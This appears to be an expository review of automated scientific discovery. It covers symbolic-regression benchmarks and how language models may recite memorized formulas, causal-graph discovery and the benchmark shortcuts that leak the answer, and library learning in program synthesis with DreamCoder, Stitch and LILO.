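ERBench, which Kahlmeyer and colleagues released in June 2026, tests exact recovery on 1,000 secret formulas. Users download data points, run their own method and submit the resulting formulas to a website, which returns only overall scores. Each download shuffles the problems, data points and variables, so users can't piece together the answers over several attempts.

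The benchmark also accepts a formula that differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor, so x² + 7 would count as a recovery of x². It compares each formula with the true one at 1,000 random points, with every input between −100 and 100 regardless of where the training data lay, so a formula that matches only within the training range fails.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five methods with their default settings, along with ordinary linear regression as a baseline. PySR, gplearn and Operon evolve expression trees. DSR trains a neural network to propose formulas, and E2E uses a network that has already trained on many pairs of formulas and data. These are the averages over five runs:

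| Method | Exact recovery | Jaccard index (higher is better) | Tree edit distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

The last two columns give partial credit. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct subexpressions that two formulas share by the number that appear in either. For example, (x + y)·z and (x + y) + z share x, y, z and x + y, but the complete expressions differ, so the index is 4/6, or about 0.67. Tree edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one formula's expression tree into the other's. The distance here is 1, because only the multiplication has to change to addition.

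Linear regression never recovered a formula, but it had the second-best tree edit distance and a Jaccard index close to those of DSR and gplearn. It scores well on these measures because it uses the right variables and adds little else. Suppose the true formula is x·sin(y) and the linear answer, ignoring its coefficients, is x + y. Together they contain five distinct subexpressions and share two of them, x and y, so the Jaccard index is 0.4, although the linear answer has none of the right operators. A long formula with many wrong parts would score lower even if it fitted the data much better.

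When PySR misses the true equation, its formula is usually a poor guide to the equation's parts. PySR's average index of 0.49 includes the 29% of formulas it recovered, which should score close to 1, so the wrong formulas must average about 0.28. That is hardly more than linear regression scores over the whole benchmark. Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead interpret the 0.49 to mean that PySR's wrong formulas share about half their parts with the true ones.

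Recovery depends most on the length of the true equation. PySR recovered nearly all of the Feynman equations with one to three operators and almost none of those with more than 13. Noise reduced recovery and extra data improved it, but both effects were smaller. The 29% therefore describes one collection of formulas under default settings. PySR's chance of being right about a new dataset could be much higher if the true law is short, or much lower if it is long.

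Pretrained networks are also sensitive to where the inputs lie. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested three of them on x², first with inputs distributed as in each network's training data and then with the inputs shifted. Recovery fell sharply after the shift.

### Recovery from real measurements

Scientific data are often scarcer and messier than benchmark data. Cranmer tested six methods on nine laws that scientists originally found from observations, using the historical data where possible and simulated noisy data otherwise. PySR found seven of the laws in all five attempts at each, but never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths that hydrogen emits. It succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts, while DSR, the next best method, succeeded in 22. Four of the six methods never found Hubble's law, which is a linear equation.

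These results favour PySR in some ways, because Cranmer wrote the program, judged the formulas by eye, and counted an attempt as successful if the law appeared anywhere on the Pareto front. A scientist who didn't already know the law would still have to choose it from the formulas on the front.

Aldeia and colleagues included the same nine laws in SRBench 2.0, a much larger comparison of 25 methods on 24 datasets, with 30 runs of each. Half the datasets were general prediction problems and half came from physics and astronomy. Only one method, ITEA, retrieved a first-principles law, Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to the logarithm of their pulsation period.

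Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up the test. They standardized every variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In years and Earth–sun distances, Kepler's law is P = a^1.5, but standardizing the variables adds several constants. The researchers also withheld a quarter of each dataset and treated PySR as returning one formula, while Cranmer gave it all the data and examined the whole front.

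On almost every physics dataset, the methods found formulas that were either more accurate than the accepted law but longer, or shorter but less accurate. When the data are noisy, the most accurate formula may not be the law. Hubble's law, for example, doesn't fit Hubble's own measurements perfectly, so a longer formula with a better score may be fitting the measurement errors.

SRBench 2.0 had no overall winner on the general prediction problems. Some methods that did poorly overall did best on particular datasets, and more accurate formulas were often more complex. On one dataset, for example, FFX was the most accurate method, while Rils-Rols was almost as accurate with a smaller formula. Most of the leading methods adjusted the constants in their formulas numerically.

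Energy use depended heavily on the software. The two methods that used the most energy were written in Python, and Operon, which used the third most, used some of it to tune its own settings. Methods that ran on graphics processors used about as much energy as the others.

None of these measures shows whether a specialist would find a formula useful. SRBench++, a 2024 benchmark by de França and colleagues, therefore had experts rate the interpretability of formulas for problems from their own fields. It also included separate tests of extrapolation, resistance to noise and the ability to ignore irrelevant variables. Experts can identify formulas that make no scientific sense, but their ratings cannot replace a test of exact recovery, because a wrong formula may look plausible.

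### Language models and memorized formulas

Newer methods use a language model to propose formulas. In LLM-SR, the model writes each formula as a short Python function with its constants left blank. A numerical optimizer fills in the constants, and the search then builds on the best functions. The model also receives the names of the variables and a description of the problem, so it might suggest exponential decay for a chemical reaction.

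But the same information may let the model reproduce a textbook equation from memory without learning anything from the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a small Llama model tested on the Feynman equations. The model's error dropped abruptly within the first few attempts, whereas in a real search it would have fallen gradually.

Their benchmark contains 239 problems designed to keep language models from reciting memorized equations. For 111 of them, the researchers solved a Feynman equation for a different variable, such as rewriting E = mv²/2 as m = 2E/v². They removed any that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might contain the standard term −kA and the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

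GPT-4o judged whether each answer had the right form, ignoring the values of its constants. It agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130 problems. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the problems with invented terms, the highest score in any one field was 28.1%, in materials science, and most scores were far lower. In chemistry, LLM-SR with the Llama model fitted 67% of the problems to within 10% but found the right form for only 8%.

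The language models in that study were small and are now old. The benchmark may not have eliminated memorization either. *A-SR* (2026) notes that a rearranged equation can keep recognizable pieces of the original and that a problem's description can still provide hints.

In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the problems with invented terms require a language model's scientific knowledge. They built a library of at most 60 simple terms for each problem, including powers, exponentials, sines and products of variables. Their program never saw the variables' names or meanings. It started with the plain variables and added whichever term reduced the error most, up to five times, adjusting all the constants at each step.

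The table compares this fixed library with published results on the same 129 problems, one more than in the original count. SR-Scientist is a language-model agent that uses software tools to analyse data and test formulas.

| Method | Fits within 1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |

Adding a language model's suggestions to the full library made almost no difference to the fit. When Yao and colleagues restricted the library to polynomials, the same kind of suggestions raised the share of good fits from 27.5% to 58.1%. The suggestions helped when they supplied terms the library lacked, but the full library already contained most of the terms these problems needed.

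The percentages for the right form are less comparable, because the methods had different search budgets and judging rules. For the fixed library, a language model had to approve an answer ten times out of ten, but it could ignore extra terms. Even so, the gap between fitting the data and finding the right form is large for every method.

More recent systems have mainly reported better fits. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automatically improved the instructions and workflow around a language model, which could direct a search program such as PySR. In October 2026 it reported fits within 1% on 57% to 65% of the 129 problems, depending on the model, compared with 33% for PySR alone. The fixed library did better, at 77.7%, but the paper used open models with no more than 35 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for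 Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) also counts a problem as solved if the formula fits within a set tolerance, so neither paper's score establishes that a system found the right equation.

### When a wrong formula is good enough

Exact recovery may be too strict a standard for many uses. Udrescu and colleagues point out that, on the mainstream view, every known formula in science is an approximation. The classical formula for kinetic energy gives an answer 19% too low at half the speed of light, but less than 0.01% too low at 1% of the speed of light, so an engineer designing a train has no reason to use Einstein's version.

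A formula is also easier to check than a neural network with the same accuracy. A reviewer can work out a formula's largest possible value, find inputs that would make it divide by zero, and see which variables it ignores. The tanh formula for the planets fits very well, but anyone who knows that tanh levels off can see that the formula puts a limit on orbital periods, which is a reason to reject it.

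A wrong formula is therefore good enough when people will use the formula itself, its inputs will stay within the tested range, and its remaining errors are too small to matter. Kahlmeyer and colleagues likewise accept that an approximation is enough for engineering, where the aim is often reliable prediction within a known range.

Outside that range, the form matters much more. In one of their examples, a polynomial closely matched a cooling object's temperature for the first 35 minutes, then predicted that the object would become colder than the room. Udrescu and colleagues warn that people may trust a formula too much in conditions where nobody has tested it.

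Shojaee and colleagues found that systems that more often had the right form also tended to predict better outside the training range, but the relationship is loose. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, about 40% of the fixed library's formulas remained almost exact on data outside the training range, twice the share that the judge accepted as having the right form. Some may have been correct formulas that the strict judging rule rejected, and others may have been close approximations over the range tested.

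A formula can suggest what to investigate even if its accurate predictions don't establish what causes what, or which terms belong in a theory. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose terms and kept those that most improved predictions on separate data. In genetic data, the method found a relationship between DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, and pauses by the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The researchers then treated cells and sequenced their genetic material, and the results supported the relationship. This experiment was much stronger evidence than the formula's fit, and it didn't require every term in the formula to be correct.

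## When does a causal graph learned from data match the real causes?

A causal graph describes what would happen if someone changed one of its variables. A formula can predict well without providing this information. A barometer reading predicts rain, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The graph's nodes are variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y even if every other variable in the graph stayed the same. Most methods assume that the arrows never form a loop.

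Causal discovery means learning a causal graph from data. The data are usually observational, meaning they come from a system nobody deliberately disturbed. The flipping tests that evolutionary optimizers use can show that two variables interact, but a causal graph must also show which one affects the other.

### Learning arrows from independence

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this is true once the third is known. Suppose rain causes accidents only by making roads wet. Rain and accidents are then related, but among days with equally wet roads, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict accidents.

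The graph for this example is a chain, X → Y → Z. The reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the common cause X ← Y → Z imply the same independence, that of X and Z given Y. Graphs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent, and no independence test can distinguish them.

A collider, X → Y ← Z, leaves a different pattern. Rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, and they may be unrelated. But if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler probably ran, so the two causes become dependent once the state of the lawn is known.

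The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, uses this difference. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge when it finds the pair independent, either outright or given other variables. It also records which variables it conditioned on. Then it looks for cases where X and Z both have an edge to Y but not to each other. If Y was not among the variables that made X and Z independent, Y must be a collider. Here are the results for two simple systems:

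| Test | Y = 2X + noise, Z = Y + noise | Y = 2X + Z + noise |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | dependent | dependent |
| Y and Z | dependent | dependent |
| X and Z | dependent | independent |
| X and Z given Y | independent | not needed |
| PC's report | X — Y — Z | X → Y ← Z |

In the first system, PC leaves both edges without arrowheads because three different graphs fit the results.

### Searching for the best-scoring graph

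Score-based methods treat causal discovery as an optimization problem. They give each graph a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalizes extra arrows, then search for the best graph. There are 25 possible graphs on three variables and about 4 × 10^18 on ten, so most methods search by adding or removing one arrow at a time.

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced this step-by-step search with a continuous one. Their method, NOTEARS, stores the graph as a table W of weights, where each weight is the strength of one possible arrow. It minimizes the squared error of predicting each variable from its causes, plus a penalty on the weights, subject to the condition

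h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

Here d is the number of variables, W∘W is the table with every weight squared, and tr adds up the diagonal of a table. The exponential adds up all the loops in the graph, counting loops with stronger arrows more, so h is zero only when the graph has no loops. For two variables with an arrow of weight 1 in each direction, h is about 1.09, and it falls smoothly to zero as either arrow's weight shrinks to zero. Because h changes smoothly, standard numerical methods can adjust all the weights at once.

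The search can still stop short of the best graph, because Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that it reaches a point where small changes no longer improve the result. *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning* (2026) notes that later methods replace h with other smooth conditions, but that the optimization remains difficult.

### When effects cancel

PC assumes causal faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph and none from effects that cancel out. This assumption is about the system under study, so it is separate from whether a report is faithful.

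Suppose a building's heating responds to an outdoor sensor. Let X be how cold it is outside, Y the heating output and Z the indoor temperature, each relative to its average:

Y = 2X + noise

Z = Y − 2X + noise

Cold weather cools the room directly, but it also turns up the heating, which warms the room by the same amount. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves Z equal to the sum of the two noise terms. X and Z are therefore uncorrelated, even though X affects Z both directly and through the heating.

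The true graph has the arrows X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z. PC finds X and Z independent without conditioning on anything, so it removes the edge between them and treats Y as a collider. It reports X → Y ← Z, which omits one real arrow and reverses another. According to this graph, warming the room would make the heating work harder, and turning up the heating would not warm the room.

More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake. If X and both noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1, the data look exactly as if X and Z were independent and Y were 2X + Z/2 plus a smaller noise term. Even an experiment that changed X would fit the wrong graph, because Y would respond and Z would not. To detect the mistake, someone would have to change Y or Z directly.

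Minimizing squared error works better here, because with these noise terms the true graph has a total mean squared error of 3, against 3.5 for PC's graph. This fits Zheng and colleagues' point that the theory behind NOTEARS's squared-error score doesn't require the causal faithfulness condition. But the theory does require the noise terms to have equal or known variances, which depend on the units of measurement.

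### Near-cancellations and finite data

Exact cancellation is unlikely if the strengths of effects vary at random, though control systems like the heating can produce it by design. Near-cancellation is more common and can cause the same errors. If the second equation were Z = Y − 1.95X + noise, the correlation between X and Z would be about 0.035. With 1,000 samples, a standard test at the 5% level would detect it only about 20% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 6,300 samples.

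The strong version of the condition therefore sets a threshold, λ. Whenever the graph implies that two variables are dependent, with or without conditioning on other variables, the size of their correlation must exceed λ. A method should need fewer samples when the system satisfies the condition for a larger λ.

Large graphs are less likely to satisfy the strong condition because it must hold for more combinations of a pair of variables and a set of others to condition on. Six variables give 240 such combinations, ten give 11,520, and thirty give more than 100 billion. Uhler and colleagues proved in 2013 that, for linear systems and any fixed λ, the share of systems meeting the condition falls exponentially with the size and density of the graph.

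Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found a similar pattern in simulated nonlinear systems. Even among sparse graphs with six variables, only about half the systems met the condition at λ = 0.03, and about 20% did at λ = 0.1. The share fell as they added variables or arrows.

They also compared four methods that use neural networks to model how each variable depends on its causes. Earlier papers had tested such methods on different data, so Olko and colleagues gave all four the same datasets, similar networks and a systematic search for good settings. They generated 30 random graphs of each size and did not penalize a method for choosing a different graph from the same Markov equivalence class. The F1 score combines the share of reported edges that are real with the share of real edges that the method reports, and a perfect score is 1:

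| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiBS | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| BayesDAG | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| DCDI | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| SDCD | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

No method was best at every size. On the ten-variable graphs, the best reported graphs needed an average of about 17 edge additions, deletions or reversals to match the true graphs. More data helped surprisingly little, as DiBS stopped improving at about 800 samples and DCDI at about 250.

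Olko and colleagues tested whether the errors came from the search by scoring every possible graph instead. They used only five variables and, for every possible set of causes, trained a separate network with the same design as the networks that generated the data. With 8,000 samples, this procedure recovered 35 of 90 structures, only one more than with 2,500, and almost a quarter of the edges were wrong on average. The remaining errors therefore came mainly from estimating the scores with limited data.

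The strong condition is moderately linked to accuracy. Across 90 ten-variable systems, the methods made fewer errors where the estimated λ was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.46. A low λ can also result from a single weak effect with no cancellation, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from cancelling effects.

### How simulated benchmarks leaked the answer

Researchers usually test causal discovery on simulated data because they know its true graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that in common simulations the variance of each variable reveals the causal order.

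In these simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise, so effects tend to have higher variance than their causes. Reisach and colleagues measured this pattern with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, while 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in all their linear settings, which resembled those of earlier papers.

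They then wrote a deliberately simple baseline, which sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. It matched NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM, on the raw data. They then standardized the data, which makes every variance 1 without changing the true graph. After this, the baseline did no better than a random order. NOTEARS also did far worse and failed to recover even the correct Markov equivalence class.

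The heating example shows why units matter when a method minimizes squared error. If someone records X in units that make its numbers ten times larger, the true graph's total error rises from 3 to 102, almost all of it from X. A graph with all three arrows reversed has a total error of only about 17.6, because it predicts X from the other variables. The best-scoring graph is now completely backwards, although nothing about the building has changed.

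Researchers disagree about exactly why NOTEARS loses accuracy. According to *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024), later critics pointed out that NOTEARS doesn't always do well when varsortability is high, and that standardizing breaks its assumption of equal noise variances. Under either explanation, NOTEARS's success depended on information that users rarely have, because the units of real measurements are mostly set by convention.

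*Composable Causality* (2026) found the same problem with DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series. Standardizing the data lowered DYNOTEARS's F1 score from 0.99 to 0.82, and the score for sorting by variance from 0.93 to 0.81. A random order scored 0.79 both before and after standardization, because the shortcut could apply to only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph. The gap between DYNOTEARS and the best competing method shrank from 0.23 to 0.05.

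Standardized data can still reveal causal direction. In a simulated chain, later variables usually have stronger correlations with their neighbours, because the noise added at each step is small compared with the variance already built up. Reisach and colleagues used this pattern to guess the direction of chains of ten variables. Sorting by variance was right 99.4% of the time on raw data. On standardized data, it was right 50.0% of the time, while sorting by the strength of the correlations was right 97.0% of the time.

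*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) presents a method that sorts variables by a related clue, how well all the other variables predict each one. Where this clue was strong, the method outperformed the PC algorithm on standardized data. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes standardizing each variable as it is generated in a simulation, so that benchmarks can test whether an algorithm uses anything besides this clue.

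### Tests on real systems

Real data rarely come with a known causal graph. On a widely used dataset of 11 proteins with 853 observations, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57, which means the variables' variances revealed little about their causal order. Most algorithms did about as well on this dataset as a random order or a graph with no arrows.

For *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two machines whose causal relationships they could check. One is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors. It has 32 variables, 21 of which a computer can set. The other is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers and light sensors. It has 41 variables, 32 of which a computer can set. The researchers drew each machine's causal graph from known physics and their own experiments, then checked it with randomized experiments.

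They tried three methods. GES, which searches for a high-scoring graph, used only observational data, while UT-IGSP used data from experiments without information about which variables the experimenters had changed. Both found the light source's strong, linear effects on the sensors and the electric current, but had trouble with the polarizers, whose effect is nonlinear, and with small extra lights that matter only when little other light reaches the sensors. The third method, PCMCI+, extends PC to time series. On the wind tunnel, it missed most of the arrows and did about as well as random guessing, although the data matched the conditions it was designed for.

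These are simple machines with accurate sensors and plentiful data, so failures on them are a bad sign for messier systems. The reference graphs may still lack some weak effects, and a method that correctly found those effects would then look wrong.

People often want causal graphs because predictions based on causes should still hold when the environment changes. The chamber experiments also gave some support to this idea. When the researchers changed various settings, a model that predicted a light reading only from the reading's direct causes was the most stable. Models that used additional variables were more accurate on the original data but did worse when those variables changed.

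Nastl and Hardt (2024) found no such advantage in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains, and selected by hand the features that plausibly cause the outcome. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only these features, in both the original domain and the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Selecting features with causal discovery algorithms instead of by hand did not improve the results.

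The two results are compatible. The chamber experiments deliberately disturbed particular variables, while the differences between Nastl and Hardt's domains may have been mild enough for non-causal features to remain useful. Their study shows that a list of causes can be correct without improving prediction. A later version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used their lists to check a method that tries to select causes, and on four of six datasets the method chose more of the listed causes than random selection would.

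Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*. They followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters and asked which of 71 types of corporate action, such as a plan to close an operation, directly affect each of 11 accounting items, such as revenue. Three annotators judged each pair of action and item without seeing the data, labelling 222 pairs direct and 429 not direct. The study excluded the other 130 pairs as uncertain.

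Each method gave every pair a score. The researchers measured how often a direct pair scored higher than one that was not direct, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They ranked the pairs in two ways because each corrects for a different shortcut.

The within-action ranking compares the effects of one action on different items, so a method doesn't gain credit just because common actions are easier to detect. But a method can still do well by learning which items rarely respond to anything. A ranking that used no company data, only how often annotators labelled each item's other pairs as direct, scored 0.860.

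The within-target ranking removes that shortcut by comparing each pair with other pairs that involve the same item. A method that relies only on which items tend to respond scores 0.5.

| Method | Within action | Within target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.571 |
| Longitudinal LiNGAM | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| VAR Granger | 0.620 | 0.579 |
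| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD | 0.541 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.501 |

The first two rows are simple baselines. Cross-correlation only measures how closely an action and a later value of an item move together, yet no discovery method beat it. Its lead is clear within actions but uncertain within targets, where its 90% interval (0.585 to 0.698) overlaps that of VAR Granger, the best discovery method (0.528 to 0.630). The comparison favored the discovery methods in one respect, because the researchers chose each method's best settings using the same labels they scored it on. However, they lacked the resources to tune PCMCI+ fully.

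Part of the problem was a lack of data about rare actions. An action had to occur about 750 times for an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation to be detected 80% of the time, and 132 of the 222 direct pairs involved actions with too few occurrences. Companies also tend to take several actions at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues then gave a statistical test the experts' list of causes to condition on, so it didn't have to discover them. For items such as income and cash flow, the within-action score fell from 0.647 to 0.533, although conditioning on a complete and correct graph should make direct pairs easier to distinguish. Most of the associations that should have disappeared remained, so the experts' graph may lack some causes, or the companies may share causes that nobody recorded. Annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222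 direct pairs, so some of the apparent errors could be labeling errors.

### What makes a causal graph more trustworthy

Experiments help most when they change the variable whose effect is in doubt. In the heating example, turning up the heating independently of the weather would show that Y affects Z. Olko and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that data from experiments could replace the causal faithfulness condition, though they didn't test this. Even with data from experiments, UT-IGSP missed weak effects.

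A report should also distinguish the arrows that the data determine from those they don't. PC does this by leaving the undetermined edges without arrowheads. A person who reads X — Y — Z then knows that the data do not show whether changing Y would affect Z. A method that picks one graph from the equivalence class and draws every arrow hides this uncertainty. However, undirected edges mark only the ambiguity that the method detects. In the heating example, PC draws the wrong arrow, and nothing in its output marks that arrow as uncertain.

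Comparing the learned graph with the tests used to build it can reveal some violated assumptions. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, propose a coherency score, the share of the algorithm's independence tests that agree with its final graph. In one of their examples, X affects Y directly and also through Z and then W, and the two effects cancel. PC removes the edge between X and Y because its test finds them independent, but it returns the chain X — Z — W — Y, which implies that they are dependent. On a standard dataset of car specifications, the score was 0.917 even though PC reported no conflicts, so at least one test was wrong or the data don't fit the kind of graph PC assumes.

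A perfect score does not prove that the graph is right. In another of their examples, the true graph is X → Y → Z and each effect has a strength of only 0.2, so the correlation between X and Z is about 0.04. With 1,000 samples, a standard test would miss that correlation about three times in four. PC would then report X → Y ← Z, and this wrong graph would get a perfect score because it fits all of PC's test results. PC's wrong graph for the heating system would also get a perfect score.

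Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend checking the data before running any method, including how often each action occurs, how often actions coincide and whether a few extreme values dominate. They also recommend reporting the score of a ranking based on the labels alone, which beat every method in their study.

Other tests are designed to show that a proposed graph is wrong. One runs a discovery algorithm on different subsets of the variables and checks whether the resulting graphs are compatible. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) presents tests that need only one unusual event, such as a fault in a cloud service. These tests rely on the idea that a weak disturbance rarely causes a strong one.

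The analyst first identifies the variable where the event began, or at least limits how many such variables there could be. For every other variable, the test calculates the probability of a value at least as extreme as the observed one, given the values of its causes in the proposed graph. If the graph is right, very small probabilities should be rare. If L variables are tested and the smallest probability is p, one version of the test gives an overall p-value of 1 − (1 − p)^L. This limits how often the test rejects a correct graph, provided the analyst knows how the variables normally behave and did not choose the event because it looked unusual.

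Suppose a fault raises the heating output by 8 units. The indoor temperature also rises by about 8, to nearly six standard deviations above its average. Nothing causes the indoor temperature in PC's graph, so the probability of such a value under that graph is less than one in ten million, and the test rejects the graph. If an extreme cold spell occurred instead, its two effects on the room would cancel as usual, and the test would not reject the wrong graph.

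## How do program-synthesis systems find reusable parts, and do the parts match human ones?

In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that does a given job. A program describes a procedure, whereas a formula or a causal graph describes relationships between variables, and a program made of separate functions already divides its procedure into parts. Some systems, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use a language model to evolve programs, and others extract programs from trained neural networks. Library-learning systems solve many related tasks and collect the functions that their solutions share, so they return both programs and a set of reusable functions for writing more.

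### Searching for a program that fits the examples

The user provides a few pairs of inputs and outputs, along with a small programming language whose basic operations, called primitives, suit the type of task. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, give the example of turning the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. One program that does this has three steps:

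- Subtract 2 from every number, which gives [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].
- Keep only the positive numbers, which gives [7, 2].
- Double every number, which gives [14, 4].

An enumerative synthesizer tries one program after another until it finds one that reproduces every example. With 20 possible operations at each step, there are 8,000 three-step programs, 3.2 million five-step programs and about 4 × 10^41 programs with 32 steps. Several programs may fit the same examples, including a useless one that only lists the given answers, so most systems prefer short programs.

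A learned prior changes the order of the search by giving each operation a probability. A program's probability is the product of its operations' probabilities. If all 20 operations are equally likely, the right five-step program has a probability of 1 in 3.2 million. If a neural network uses the examples to give each correct operation a probability of one half, the program's probability rises to 1 in 32, and a search in order of probability finds it within 32 attempts. At one half per operation, a 32-step program could still take about four billion attempts, so making programs shorter also helps.

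### Compressing solutions into a library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, presented a system of that name that repeats three stages:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, with a neural network as a guide, and keeps up to five solutions to each task.
2. It rewrites the solutions to expose shared pieces, then adds the pieces that compress the solutions most to its library as new functions.
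3. It retrains the network on the solved tasks and on random programs written with the new library.

The second stage minimizes description length, the combined length of the library and of all the solutions written with it. Suppose ten programs each contain the same pattern of six tokens, where a token is one symbol, such as an operation or a number. The ten copies take up 60 tokens. Defining the pattern once takes six tokens and calling it ten times takes ten more, for a total of 16. In general, replacing n copies of a pattern of s tokens saves

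ns − s − n

tokens, which is 44 here. A pattern that occurs only once isn't worth defining, because the definition and the call together take one token more than the original. The saving depends only on length and frequency, so a frequent coincidence can enter the library while a meaningful idea that has occurred once cannot.

Programs may share structure that is hidden until the system rewrites them. In one example, DreamCoder had a program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number, both written with very basic primitives. By rewriting them, it discovered `map`, a function that applies a given function to each item in a list. There were about 10^14 possible rewritings, which DreamCoder represented in a data structure with a million nodes.

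New functions can also use earlier ones. On list tasks, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find the maximum, then to find the nth largest number, and then to sort by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, compared with 32 when written with only the primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the longer version would take more than 10^72 years. A larger library offers more choices at each step, but the shorter program length has a far greater effect on the size of the search. Even with 40 functions instead of 20, there are only about 100 million five-call programs.

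A person who has checked the nth-largest function can see why the method works on a list of any length, which is close to what Flint wanted from a sorting program.

On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes of search for each problem. In drawing and tower-building, it solved nearly all of the new tasks, while versions without the library or the network solved no more than 60%. Ellis and colleagues describe the libraries as interpretable, and found functions for polygons, circles and spirals in the drawing library. But Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) note in *LILO* that reading a DreamCoder library can require expertise in the subject and knowledge of lambda calculus, the mathematical notation DreamCoder uses to write functions.

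### Faster compression and added names

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, made compression much faster with a tool called Stitch. It doesn't rewrite the programs first. Instead, it builds each candidate function from a pattern with holes, which it gradually fills in. In their example, three programs contain these expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
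- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

The pattern 3 + ? matches four places. Filling the hole with a product leaves three matches and gives the function 3 + a × b, which compresses these programs best but doesn't correspond to any obvious idea. Filling a hole can never add matches, so Stitch can calculate an upper limit on what any completed version of a pattern could save. It discards the pattern if it has already found a function that saves more than that limit.

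On five of DreamCoder's task collections, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries usually compressed the programs at least as well. On eight collections of 250 longer programs, which were too large for DreamCoder, Stitch learned functions from some of the programs, and these functions made the other programs 2.6 to 11.6 times more compact. This took at most about a minute.

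Stitch is fast, but it matches only the written form of programs, so it would not recognize 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 as two cases of doubling. It also misses functions like `map` when programs must be rewritten to expose them. Bowers and colleagues recovered many of these functions by adding a small amount of rewriting, while still using less than 2% of DreamCoder's computation.

Stitch gives its functions labels such as fn_42, which don't describe what the functions do. LILO, built by Grand and colleagues, combines Stitch with language models. One language model proposes programs from an English description of the task, alongside an enumerative search. Stitch compresses the solutions, and another language model then names and documents each new function, using its code and examples of its use. For example, it renamed fn_42, which matches a, e, i, o or u, to `vowel_regex`.

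Grand and colleagues tested these additions in three domains. The table gives the average percentage of new tasks solved over three runs:

| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
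| Language model with enumerative search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

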